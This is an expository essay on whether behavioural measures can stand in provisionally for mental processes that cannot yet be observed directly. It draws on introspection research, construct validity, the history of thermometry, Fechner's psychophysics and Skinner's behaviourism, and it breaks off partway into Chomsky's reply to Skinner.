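# Inferring how a mind works from behaviour until it can be measured directly

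## What it means to infer a mental process from behaviour

Nobody can observe another person's thinking directly, so psychologists, like everyone else, infer it from what people do and say. A long pause before an answer suggests a hard decision. A child who writes that 52 − 38 = 26 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. These inferences are about cognitive functions, the processes by which a mind takes in, stores or transforms information, or reaches a decision. People who rely on them often defend the results as provisional, good enough until somebody can observe the process itself. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how good that defence is.

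Inferring a mental process from behaviour is difficult because different processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, two people might agree with the statement "I like to go on walks" on a personality questionnaire. One of them thought about walking and noticed that they liked it, while the other remembered that friends always describe them as a keen walker.

The example comes from a post on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning. *In defense of the MBTI* discusses the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into sixteen types. Its main rival, the Big Five, scores people on five broad traits, which researchers found by looking for answers that tend to go together. The post argues that this method starts from the answers and never collects anything about how people reached them, so no amount of correlating will separate the two walkers. It proposes using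 the Jungian functions, eight modes of perceiving or judging in the typology that grew out of Carl Jung's work. One can accept the objection without accepting the proposal. The objection is also a little too strong, because people who answer from reputation may answer other questions differently too, such as whether they worry about what others think, and correlations could then pick up some trace of the difference.

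### The placeholder argument

A behavioural measure is any score, label or description built from what someone does or says, including test answers and response times. It becomes a placeholder when people use it provisionally for a process that nobody can yet measure directly. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The process matters. Two people who give the same answer by different routes may part ways when circumstances change, and may need different advice.
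2. Nobody can yet measure the process directly.
3. The process is one of the causes of behaviour, so behaviour carries some trace of it.
4. A crude measure of something that matters is better than none, provided that its users give it up when a better one arrives.

It follows that people may use the behavioural measure in the meantime.

Different writers hold different parts of this view. *In defense of the MBTI* argues that the mental process matters because knowing how you think would help you think better, and it calls theories related to the MBTI "probably our best bet" for understanding cognition. It does not present them as stand-ins for future direct measurement. The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) expected neurology to catch up one day with psychology's claims about inner events, and they thought psychologists could legitimately make such claims before then. They did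 not argue that a crude measure is better than none.

A mental process can cause a behaviour without the behaviour being a measure of that process. Suppose that half of all respondents consult their feelings and half consult their reputation. If 80 per cent of each group agree that they like walks, hearing someone agree leaves the odds between the two processes even, and a thousand statements of that sort would do the same. If the figures are 80 per cent for those who consult their feelings and 60 per cent for the others, agreement moves the odds to 4 to 3, or a 57 per cent chance that the person consulted their feelings. Ten independent statements with those figures, all answered "yes", would bring the odds to about 18 to 1, which is why questionnaires are long.

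So the argument works only if the two processes produce different behaviour in a situation that somebody observes. Otherwise the result is underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. Users must also treat a 57 per cent chance as a probability rather than a firm label. Someone who treats it as a firm label may well do worse than someone with no measure, who at least knows that they are guessing.

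### Why asking people is no way round the problem

If asked how they arrived at their answers, the two walkers may not be able to say accurately. The LessWrong post suggests that the question takes more introspection than most people can manage on the spot, and that someone who answers from reputation may answer this question from reputation too. The post offers this only as a conjecture, but psychologists have been testing similar conjectures for decades.

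The classic evidence is in a review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their own studies, run as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. (The researchers came on the effect by accident, having tried and failed to manipulate the smell of the garments.)

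They also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hard solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them mentioned this hint. Even they may not have been introspecting successfully, because Maier also tested some people by first showing them a weight twirling on a cord, a cue he had found helped nobody. All of these people credited the useless cue and denied that the real one had played any part.

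Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own responses often apply a theory about what generally causes such responses, rather than consulting a memory of the process. Their explanations are correct when the real cause is also a plausible one. The two psychologists acknowledged that their evidence was biased because they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The studies therefore show that sincere explanations can be mistaken, but provide much less evidence about how often they are mistaken in ordinary life.

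*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection, that sceptics who cite the stockings study have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might not know that position mattered and still know that they compared the pairs one by one and settled on the last. The same objection applies to arguments from Maier's hint. The distinction also helps the walkers, because the person who thought of their friends' remarks may know that they did so without knowing why those remarks came to mind.

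People can fail to notice that they were not given what they chose, and still explain why they chose it, an effect that Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) called choice blindness. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent when every later sign of detection was counted. Their explanations for the swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices, and some cited features that only the substituted face had.

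People may notice a swap without mentioning it, however, and twenty years later *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) investigated this possibility. In the first of its two experiments, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and each of them met eight swaps. They reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, and they correctly picked 83 per cent of those they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, including ones they did not report. Ten people never reported a swap, but nine of them said later that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

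The earlier experimenters observed silence and inferred a mental process, a failure to detect, but at least one other process produces the same silence. The later result does not prove that the participants of 2005 noticed too, because they faced a live card trick, whereas the later group had five seconds to look at each picture on a screen before explaining anything.

The best recent evidence in favour of introspection comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with each option varying on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute and which shortcuts they had taken. The researchers compared these reports with mathematical models fitted to the choices. For weights, the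 average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films (1 would be perfect agreement). A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants described their whole method correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Other people who saw the same choices did worse, even though they were paid more for better answers, so the participants probably knew something that their choices did not reveal.

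That corrects the more pessimistic readings of the 1977 review, at least for deliberate choices in which people know from the start that they should attend to how they choose, as these participants did. But the evidence is still behavioural, because Morris and colleagues checked the reports against an "actual" process that they had reconstructed from choices. Although nobody observed the weighing itself, the agreement between the two behavioural measures is a reason to trust both somewhat more.

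The same applies to asking the walkers what they were thinking. An answer such as "I was thinking of what my friends say" is another piece of behaviour, produced by a process of its own. It may be very good evidence, and an investigator should collect it, but the process behind the walkers' original behaviour still has to be inferred from it, just as it does from the ticks on the questionnaire.

### Summaries and claims about what exists

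Suppose an investigator collects these answers, explanations and response times, and calls one walker "self-consulting" and the other "reputation-consulting". Those labels could be either of two different kinds of claim, which MacCorquodale and Meehl distinguished.

An intervening variable only summarises regularities that people have observed. Electrical resistance is an example. Stating a wire's resistance means stating how much current a given voltage will drive through it. If 20 volts produce 2 amperes, the resistance is 20/2, or 10 ohms. This is an operational definition, one that defines a thing by the procedure for detecting or measuring it. If the readings hold up, the wire has that resistance, and the claim that it does cannot be wrong in any other way.

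To propose a hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is to claim that some unobserved thing or event exists. For example, physicists who assume that a gas consists of tiny particles bouncing off the walls of its container can derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, PV = K. They cannot derive the particle theory from the law, because PV = K contains no term for particles. The theory could therefore be false even if the law held without exception.

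A psychological term can summarise measurements or refer to a real state of the organism, and sometimes the same term is used both ways. The learning theorist Clark Hull calculated "habit strength" by multiplying functions of four measurable quantities: the number of rewards, their size, their delay, and the time between stimulus and response. MacCorquodale and Meehl pointed out that the terms of his equation could be regrouped into fifteen equivalent sets of variables, and that only convenience could decide which groupings to name. Once someone claims that habit strength is also a state of the nervous system, convenience is no longer enough, because the equation could fit every rat in the laboratory even if that claim were false.

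In the summarising sense, "self-consulting" is shorthand for a pattern of answers. It cannot be false while the pattern holds, and no discovery about the brain could replace it, because it doesn't stand for anything beyond the pattern. As a hypothetical construct, the label asserts that the person consults their own feelings between reading the question and answering it. That claim can turn out to be wrong, but only a label that makes such a claim can be a placeholder for something discovered later.

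People move from the safe sense to the risky one without saying so. MacCorquodale and Meehl complained that psychoanalysts would introduce "libido" as a general name for sexual needs and later describe it as flowing, meeting dams and returning to old channels. They advised stating openly what a construct assumes about inner events and dropping assumptions that neighbouring sciences already rule out, such as pipes in the nervous system. They granted that these judgements are best guesses while neurology is incomplete. Even so, some evidence can already count against a placeholder before anyone can measure the process.

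### Terms and positions

Psychologists today use "construct" for any attribute that a theory assigns to people to explain their behaviour, such as anxiety or working memory. They judge a measure of a construct by its reliability, how consistently it gives the same result when repeated, and its validity, how well it measures what its users say it measures. A measure can be highly reliable without being valid at all. If both walkers agree with the statement every month for ten years, the question is highly reliable, but it has no validity as a measure of how they reach their answers. It may be a fairly valid measure of whether they like walking, at least if the friends are right.

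Direct measurement means observing the process itself, for example in neurons or in the internal states of a computer program, rather than only its effects on behaviour. Widening pupils are harder to fake than a verbal report, but they are still an indirect measure because they are an effect of having noticed something.

This leaves three positions on the placeholder argument. Its defenders treat behaviour as a useful but temporary measure, to be replaced when direct measurement becomes possible. Others treat behaviour as the permanent standard, either because they think talk about minds was always about patterns of behaviour or because they would judge any inner discovery by how well it fitted those patterns. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner came close to this view, as MacCorquodale and Meehl read him. Because he had assumed nothing about inner events, findings about them could not threaten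 his account, and he could dismiss as incomplete any that clashed with his behavioural laws. A third group doubts that behaviour can identify mental processes at all. Someone in this group can accept that the two walkers think differently, and that the difference matters, and still hold that the question about walks measures only a liking for walks, or a reputation for liking them.

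## The case for behaviour as a temporary measure

People who defend behaviour as a temporary measure often cite the thermometer. Before thermometers, people judged heat by touch. They accepted the first thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt, and later came to trust thermometers more than touch. If a sense as unreliable as touch could lead to the thermometer, perhaps questionnaires could lead to something better.

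### The bootstraps argument

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made this comparison in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* while trying to solve a practical problem. Psychologists usually checked a test against a criterion, an independent standard they already trusted. For example, they could check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation. But it is hard to choose a standard for a trait such as "compulsive rigidity". Even a psychiatrist's rating, the obvious choice, may rest on slight evidence. In Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary case, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, and the deciding evidence is that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that depends on whether people count the dots in a drawing might be just as good or as poor a guide.

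Their answer was to use a fallible criterion for a while and then demote it. They described four steps by which this happened to felt warmth:

1. The expansion of a column of mercury turned out to go together, statistically, with how hot things feel.
2. Different observers reading the mercury agreed well with one another.
3. The thermometer made other regularities tidier. Samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with the mercury.
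4. Physicists worked out the kinetic theory, a theory of unobservable small-scale events, which explained why heat makes mercury expand.

Touch eventually became a minor source of evidence about temperature. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that scientists had lifted themselves by their bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way".

They thought that intelligence testing had developed in the same way. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Without that agreement, they would have rejected it, as they had rejected reaction time as a measure of ability. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for whatever had misled the teachers or held the child back, such as personality or poor study skills.

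The histories of the thermometer and Binet's test are less alike than they look. Only step 1 depends on touch, and agreement with touch could not have justified trusting the thermometer when the two disagreed. Steps 2 to 4 provided that justification. Cronbach and Meehl described how Binet's test first agreed with teachers and was later trusted over them, but they said little about what happened in between.

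We can have good grounds for trusting a test over the judgements that first recommended it, even though nobody has observed ability itself, but we need more than the correlation between the two. Suppose that a test and teachers' judgements of the same children correlate at 0.63. If their errors are unrelated, the test might correlate at 0.9 with the children's real ability and the judgements at 0.7, since 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, or it might be the other way round. A third measure can show which is right. Say that a later examination correlates at 0.72 with the test and 0.56 with the judgements. If the three measures share nothing except ability, the square of the test's correlation with ability is 0.63 × 0.72 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the correlation is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the judgements.

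This reasoning assumes that the measures have nothing else in common. If fast readers do better on both the test and the examination, the two will agree for that reason, and people will trust the test more than they should.

### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl guarded against this kind of mistake by connecting a construct to as many different things as possible. They called the result a nomological network, a set of laws that link a construct to observations and to other constructs. The laws can be loose and statistical, but at least some must involve something observable.

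They illustrated the idea with an invented example. Suppose that scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. Saying that the test measures proneness to anxiety is a further claim, and there are other possible explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly.

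Further studies then find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Average scores are highest among patients with anxiety, followed by those with depression, people with no diagnosis, and finally those with a diagnosis of psychopathic personality. Students whose palms sweat over psychology also tend to sweat over mathematics. The scores are almost unrelated to social class, career aims or values, whereas they should be related to them if the test measured ambition.

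None of these correlations is impressive alone. A correlation of 0.45 means that the ratings and the scores share about a fifth of their variation. The argument is that it is hard to find another explanation that fits all of them. A habit of complaining might explain the questionnaire scores, and perhaps the fraternity brothers' ratings, but it is hard to see why it would make people sweat.

The network also gives the construct its meaning. One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples was a scale called "psychopathic deviate", from a widely used personality questionnaire. Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot somebody scored higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors also scored high. Supervisors thought high-scoring nurses were unafraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl invited the reader to briefly describe behaviour that would cover both the hunters and the actors, and took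 the difficulty of doing so as a sign that the scale reflects something underneath the behaviour. The difficulty could also mean that the scale mixes several things together, and successful predictions won't always be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Sometimes the network sets rough limits on how much of a test's variation reflects its construct. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36 per cent is relevant. The relevant share is therefore between 36 and 84 per cent. This range is wide, but few users of placeholders offer anything as definite.

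When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and investigators have some freedom to choose which to blame. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a test's developer may privately blame the theory when the two disagree, and that "this way lies delusion" unless the developer goes on to find a better theory and tests it on fresh data.

Their version of the argument differs from the usual placeholder argument in that they did not expect anyone to settle the matter by looking inside the head. They wrote that the constructs behind tests were "certainly not likely to be physiological", and that identifying them with something in the brain was a minor part of the work. In their account, each behavioural measure is temporary, but its replacement may well be another behavioural measure. The thermometer fits this pattern too, because the height of its mercury column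 is an effect of heat, just as a feeling of warmth is.

### Epistemic iteration and the air thermometer

In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang examined how the thermometer improved. NYU lecture slides on the book quote his definition of epistemic iteration as a process in which people create successive stages of knowledge, each building on the one before, to better serve their aims as inquirers. People start with an imperfect standard because they have no other. They use it to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

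If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, a tube of fluid that shows whether one thing is hotter than another but has no numbers, gives a single reading. People first trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with sensation, but here people trust the thermoscope over their hands. Chang thinks this is reasonable. A new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to count as a measure of the same thing, but the old one has no "unconditional authority".

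Putting numbers on the tube was harder. Makers marked the liquid's level in freezing water and in boiling water, then divided the space between into a hundred equal parts. All such thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because those points were fixed in this way, but they disagree in between. NYU's slides reproduce a table from Chang in which a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer 44 and a water thermometer 26, all at the same temperature. At most one of these liquids expands evenly as it gets hotter, and we can't tell which by touch.

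In 1772 the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc reported a test of which liquid makes the most accurate thermometer. If you mix equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, the result ought to be halfway between them, so he compared thermometer readings of mixtures with the temperatures he calculated. On his scale, where water boils at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one, and he concluded that mercury was best. But his calculation assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by each degree. John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, said that it doesn't and that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc supposed, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were cooler. They could have settled the question by measuring how much heat each degree takes, but they needed a thermometer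 they could trust to do that.

Henri Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s with a weaker test. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5°C, and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Regnault then compared two air thermometers containing air at different densities. Up to about 340°C, they never differed by more than 0.3°C. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C. He reached this result without a theory of heat, by assuming only that a thing cannot have two temperatures at once.

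Some of the air in Regnault's apparatus sat in thin tubes outside the main vessel, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, which he had just shown to be unreliable. Chang defends him on the grounds that the tubes held so little air that an error hardly mattered, mercury did well enough at those temperatures, and Regnault judged the whole instrument by whether its final readings agreed. This is a good model for a placeholder because Regnault used the faulty instrument where its faults could do little harm, and built a better one with it.

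Regnault hadn't proved that air expands evenly, because all his air thermometers could have been wrong in the same way. In a psychologist's terms, he had shown by an unusually demanding test that they were reliable, but not that they were valid. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports Chang's point that somebody could always have varied one more thing, and that at some stage Regnault had to judge the agreement good enough to proceed.

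### Operational definitions as tools

Regnault knew roughly what he wanted to measure, but psychologists often start out knowing less. In her 2025 book on operationism in psychology, the philosopher Uljana Feest argues that operational definitions help psychologists explore something they do not yet understand.

Feest thinks that psychologists have mostly used operational definitions provisionally, stating some conditions under which a concept applies so that experiments can begin, and expecting the results to change the definition. People usually think of operational definitions differently. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, which would rule out using an operational definition as a placeholder. On his view, measuring length with a ruler and measuring it with light strictly involve two different concepts.

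Her central example is implicit memory, in which past experience affects what people do without their recollecting it. Researchers study it with priming tests, in which people read a list of words, then later see the first three letters of a word and complete it with whatever comes to mind. They tend to produce words from the list. In 1984 Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler reported that patients with amnesia did this as well as people without it. But the patients did much worse than the others when the researchers told them to use the same three letters as a clue for remembering the list.

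Treating priming as the mark of implicit memory let researchers study implicit memory without knowing what it was, or even whether it was one thing. They could ask how long priming lasts, or whether it survives when people hear the words first and see them later. If the answers had shown that different priming tests depend on different processes, researchers would have had to change the definition, but the original would still have been useful.

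A reader might find this argument persuasive only for research, since a definition that researchers are free to discard is a poor basis for telling somebody what kind of mind they have. Feest's account supports using such placeholders to find things out, but gives much less support for using them on a person who wants an answer now.

### Sketches of mechanisms

An explanation, like a score, can be a placeholder. Subtracting properly involves comparing the digits in a column, borrowing from the next column if the top digit is too small, and then taking one digit from the other. A child who writes that 52 − 38 = 26 has left out the borrowing. This is a functional analysis, which explains an ability, or the lack of one, by breaking it into simpler operations. It doesn't identify which parts of the brain do the comparing.

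The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms. A full explanation would identify which components carry out each operation and how they fit together. A functional analysis leaves those components out, and it becomes a full explanation once somebody fills them in. Piccinini and Craver thought these gaps mattered because several analyses may predict the same behaviour, and knowing what the components can do helps to decide which analysis is true. On this view, a psychologist's model is legitimate but unfinished, and psychologists and neuroscientists are working on different parts of one explanation.

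Some philosophers deny that anything is missing. Daniel Weiskopf replied in the same year that a psychological model can explain an ability even if its elements do not correspond to distinct parts of the brain, since one element may depend on activity spread over many regions. Lawrence Shapiro has also defended the independence of psychological explanation. The subtraction example partly supports them. A teacher who knows that the child never borrows can predict that the child will write 71 − 46 = 35 and knows what to teach next, and it is not obvious what a list of neurons would add.

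This dispute may be partly about how to use the word "complete". Both sides treat the analysis as a claim about steps the child really goes through, which would be false of a child who had copied the answers from a neighbour. They disagree about the role of direct measurement, which would complete the explanation if Piccinini and Craver are right. If Weiskopf is right, measurement could show whether the explanation is true, but a true explanation would already be complete.

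### The coordination problem

The odds calculated earlier for the two walkers relied on an assumption about how often each kind of person agrees that they like walks. To find out how often they do, an investigator would need to know who belongs to which group, and the questionnaire was supposed to reveal that.

Philosophers call this the coordination problem, and it arises for anything that people measure indirectly. To find a quantity X that you can't observe, such as temperature, you observe Y, such as the length of a column of mercury, and work out X from a rule that connects them. Testing the rule would require comparing Y with X, but you have no values of X until you have the rule. Kellen, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology*, argue that empirical means alone cannot determine the rule. They think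 psychological theories have progressed slowly partly because psychologists have failed to face this problem, which severely limits the theoretical claims their data can support.

Gustav Fechner ran into the problem in the nineteenth century when he tried to measure the intensity of sensations. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, goes through what he did. Fechner started from a finding of Ernst Heinrich Weber's, that the smallest change people can notice is a constant fraction of what is already there. If the fraction for weights were 2 per cent, you could just tell 100 grams from 102, and 1,000 grams from 1,020. Fechner took this just noticeable difference as his unit of sensation. Each unit multiplies the weight by 1.02, so it takes 35 of them to get from 100 grams to 200, and another 35 to get from 200 to 400. Add up the units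 and sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

E = z · log R

Here E is the intensity of the sensation, R is the intensity of the stimulus, and z is a constant.

The formula holds only if every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation, and Weber's results don't establish that. If sensation instead grew in direct proportion to weight, the step from 1,000 grams to 1,020 would be ten times as big a change in sensation as the step from 100 to 102, but people would still notice the same differences. We therefore can't decide between these two rules using data about which weights people can tell apart, however much we collect.

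Fechner made other assumptions that he could not test. He took it for granted that sensation is a quantity, and that people's bodies are alike enough for him to use himself as the only subject in his weight-lifting experiments. In the 1950s S. S. Stevens asked people to judge when one sensation was half or twice as strong as another, and concluded that just noticeable differences are not equal after all. He replaced the logarithm with a power law. (His method has a coordination problem of its own, since it assumes that a sensation people call "twice as strong" really is.)

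Luchetti calls Fechner's project a successful first iteration. Researchers could use Fechner's formula to make exact predictions, and so discover where it was wrong. Fechner himself regarded his major book on the subject as a progress report. He hoped that physiologists would one day find the law connecting sensation to activity in the nervous system, which would justify his scale properly. Luchetti notes that nobody has yet provided that justification.

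Chang's answer to the coordination problem is similar. He accepts that the process is circular but denies that it is viciously so, because people can go round the circle and come out with better instruments. They look for methods that support each other, and can identify a faulty method by its disagreement with the rest. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. According to NYU's slides, zero on his scale was 1,077°F and each of his degrees equalled 130 Fahrenheit degrees. Silver melted at 28 on his scale, or 4,717°F. Rival methods used the expansion of platinum, the melting of ice or the cooling of hot objects. Each rested on assumptions as shaky as Wedgwood's, but most put the melting point of silver between 1,600 and 2,300°F. The modern figure is about 1,763°F.

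Agreement of this sort is good evidence when the methods would go wrong in different ways. Platinum and ice have little in common, so they are very unlikely to share an error. Two questionnaires might easily share one, because the same person answers both in the same mood and with the same idea of how they want to appear.

### What thermometry had

Regnault could also put two thermometers in the same bath, whereas a psychologist can't repeat a question to someone who hasn't heard it before. Everyone in the room could see the mercury, but only the person answering a questionnaire has any access to what they were thinking, which Luchetti considers a serious difference. Fechner could at least compare his sensations with weights that anyone could put on a scale, but most psychological tests have no such physical measure. They depend on words, which different people understand differently and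 one person may understand differently from day to day. Luchetti therefore warns against taking the success of Fechner's successors as grounds for optimism about the rest of psychology.

Thermometry also benefited from luck. The boiling point of water made a usable fixed point because ordinary water is full of dissolved air, which people rarely remove. De Luc suspected that this air was affecting the boiling point, and spent four weeks shaking it out of a flask of water. The purified water did not boil until 112°C. Nobody knows whether minds offer equally convenient fixed points.

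Psychological attributes may not be quantities at all. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, criticises mainstream psychometrics, the study of mental testing, for assuming that they are without seriously trying to test it. In later work he uses the example of a scale of independence in old age, which records whether people can still climb stairs, bathe, dress and so on. Someone who can do everything a neighbour can, and one thing more, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, and Michell sees no sense in asking which is the larger amount of independence. If mental abilities are like this, no future instrument will turn a ranking of them into a quantitative scale, because there are no distances between the ranks to measure.

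Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, replies that Michell equates the attribute with the list of things people can do. Psychometricians who follow Cronbach and Meehl think of it as a hidden cause of those things, and a hidden cause could be a quantity even if its effects differ in kind. He adds that Michell's description doesn't even guarantee a ranking. If one person can climb stairs but not bathe, and another can bathe but not climb stairs, neither ranks above the other. But he also argues that the optimists need to propose detailed quantitative theories and test them, as the physicists did, rather than just say that temperature took centuries. For most human attributes, he says, they have no such theories.

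Uher (2025) takes a harsher view in *Statistics is not measurement*. She argues that psychometric methods cannot solve the coordination problem, and that the numbers they produce may be useful for prediction but justify no conclusions about the mind. On rating scales, for example, researchers commonly score "strongly disagree" as 1 and "neither agree nor disagree" as 3, as though having no opinion were a larger amount of something. This is a strong objection to treating such scores as measurements, but a weaker one to the whole bootstraps argument, because a test that predicts sweat, the effects of electric shock and other people's judgements is connected to the world in ways that don't depend on how anyone numbered the answers.

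The coordination problem applies to the walkers' case, though the dispute about quantities doesn't, because consulting your feelings and consulting your reputation are different processes rather than different amounts of one process. With enough varied questions, an investigator might find that the answers fall into two clusters, and could estimate how people in each cluster tend to respond. But the clusters alone wouldn't show that the people in one of them consult their feelings. To show that, the investigator would need the equivalent of Regnault's second thermometer or Cronbach and Meehl's electric shocks, such as an experiment that changes people's reputations without changing their feelings.

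Cronbach and Meehl held that until such evidence arrives, nobody is justified in basing a final decision about a person on the test. They thought it could at best suggest ideas about the person, which other evidence must then confirm.

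## The view that behaviour is not a temporary measure

Cronbach and Meehl expected better tests to replace the ones they had, and Fechner hoped that physiologists would one day justify his scale. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that the inner states such psychologists proposed were the temporary substitute, rather than the measures of behaviour. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), he argued that they invent inner states when they lack a good measure of behaviour, and have little reason to keep those states once they find one.

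### Skinner's argument

Skinner used "theory" narrowly, to mean an explanation of behaviour that appeals to events somewhere else, described in different terms. "The rat presses the lever because it expects food" is a theory in this sense, and so is "The rat presses the lever because its synapses have changed", even if a physiologist can see the synapses. Skinner doubted that a science of behaviour needs such events, though he did not deny that they happen or that other sciences could study them. His argument would therefore still apply if a perfect scanner could measure the brain directly.

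Suppose a rat presses a lever when a light comes on, because in the past pressing has produced food whenever the light was on. A psychologist says that the rat expects food. The psychologist infers this expectation only from the light, the food and the pressing, so it adds nothing to what could already be predicted from them. It doesn't offer a new way to control the rat either, because changing what the rat expects requires changing when the food arrives. The expectation also needs explaining, which Skinner thought was at least as hard as explaining the pressing. People tend not to notice this, because "it expects food" sounds like an answer. Skinner suspected that the main effect of learning theory so far had been to create "a false sense of security".

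His alternative was to find a measure of behaviour that changes in an orderly way, and relate it to things an experimenter can vary. Most of the usual measures failed. Rats do not press a lever harder as they learn, and a pigeon's reaction time depends heavily on whether it is already standing in front of the key. But the rate at which an animal repeats a response rises as it learns, falls as it unlearns, and can vary by a factor of about a thousand. A pigeon may peck four or five thousand times an hour for fifteen hours.

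Skinner's best example of an unnecessary inner state is "reaction inhibition". When food stops coming, an animal gradually stops responding. Some psychologists explained this by supposing that each response adds to a state that suppresses later ones, and that harder responses add more. Skinner described an experiment in which a pigeon wore a jacket that left only its head and neck free. The experimenter moved the bird nearer to the key or further away while it pecked for occasional food. If hard pecks built up inhibition, the bird should have stayed slow for a while after returning to an easy distance, but it sped up at once. Skinner also trained pigeons on irregular schedules in which they sometimes went 21 minutes without food. When he then cut off the food altogether, one bird pecked more than 6,000 times with little change in rate. This makes it hard to believe that inhibition from a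 few hundred pecks stops an ordinary pigeon.

When food stops, a pigeon may peck more slowly because its situation has changed. Nine pigeons had learned to peck at a yellow triangle. When Skinner replaced it with a red one and stopped the food, they slowed down sharply. When he brought back the yellow triangle, still without food, they immediately pecked fast again. Stopping the food also makes the situation unfamiliar, since the bird no longer eats between pecks, and that might slow it in the same way as a red triangle.

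Skinner could distinguish two ways of solving a problem without mentioning the pigeon's mind. One pigeon had to peck whichever of two side keys matched the colour of a middle key. It made many correct matches, but it was responding only when the middle key was red, and then choosing red. Skinner broke this habit by rewarding the opposite colour for a time, and when he went back to rewarding matches, the pigeon matched both colours. He could describe the change using only a record of which pecks followed which colours, without saying that the pigeon had grasped the rule. He could treat the two walkers similarly. If they really differ, varying the right condition, such as what their friends say about them, should reveal a difference in their behaviour.

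This is a good argument against inner states that merely rename what an experimenter has already seen. It is weaker against inner states in general, as one of Skinner's own experiments helps to show. He trained twenty pigeons to peck at a pattern, then tested small groups of them over the next four years. One bird that had not seen the pattern for four years struck the key within two seconds and pecked about 700 times in the next hour. Whatever connected the training with the pecking had been inside the bird all that time. Skinner could leave it out of his explanation because he knew the bird's history and nothing had interfered with the bird since, but a brain injury might have stopped the pecking without changing that history.

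Nobody has a full record of a person's past. No one recorded what the walkers' friends said to them over the years, for example, so a reasonable guess about how they now decide may predict their behaviour better than the few known facts about their past.

### Chomsky's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known attack on Skinner's programme after Skinner extended it to language in a 1957 book. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) accepted as obvious that, without independent evidence from neurophysiology, people have to infer an organism's structure from its behaviour and from outside events. But he expected that predicting a complex organism or machine would require knowing how it processes input, and he was surprised by Skinner's claim that the speaker contributes almost nothing.

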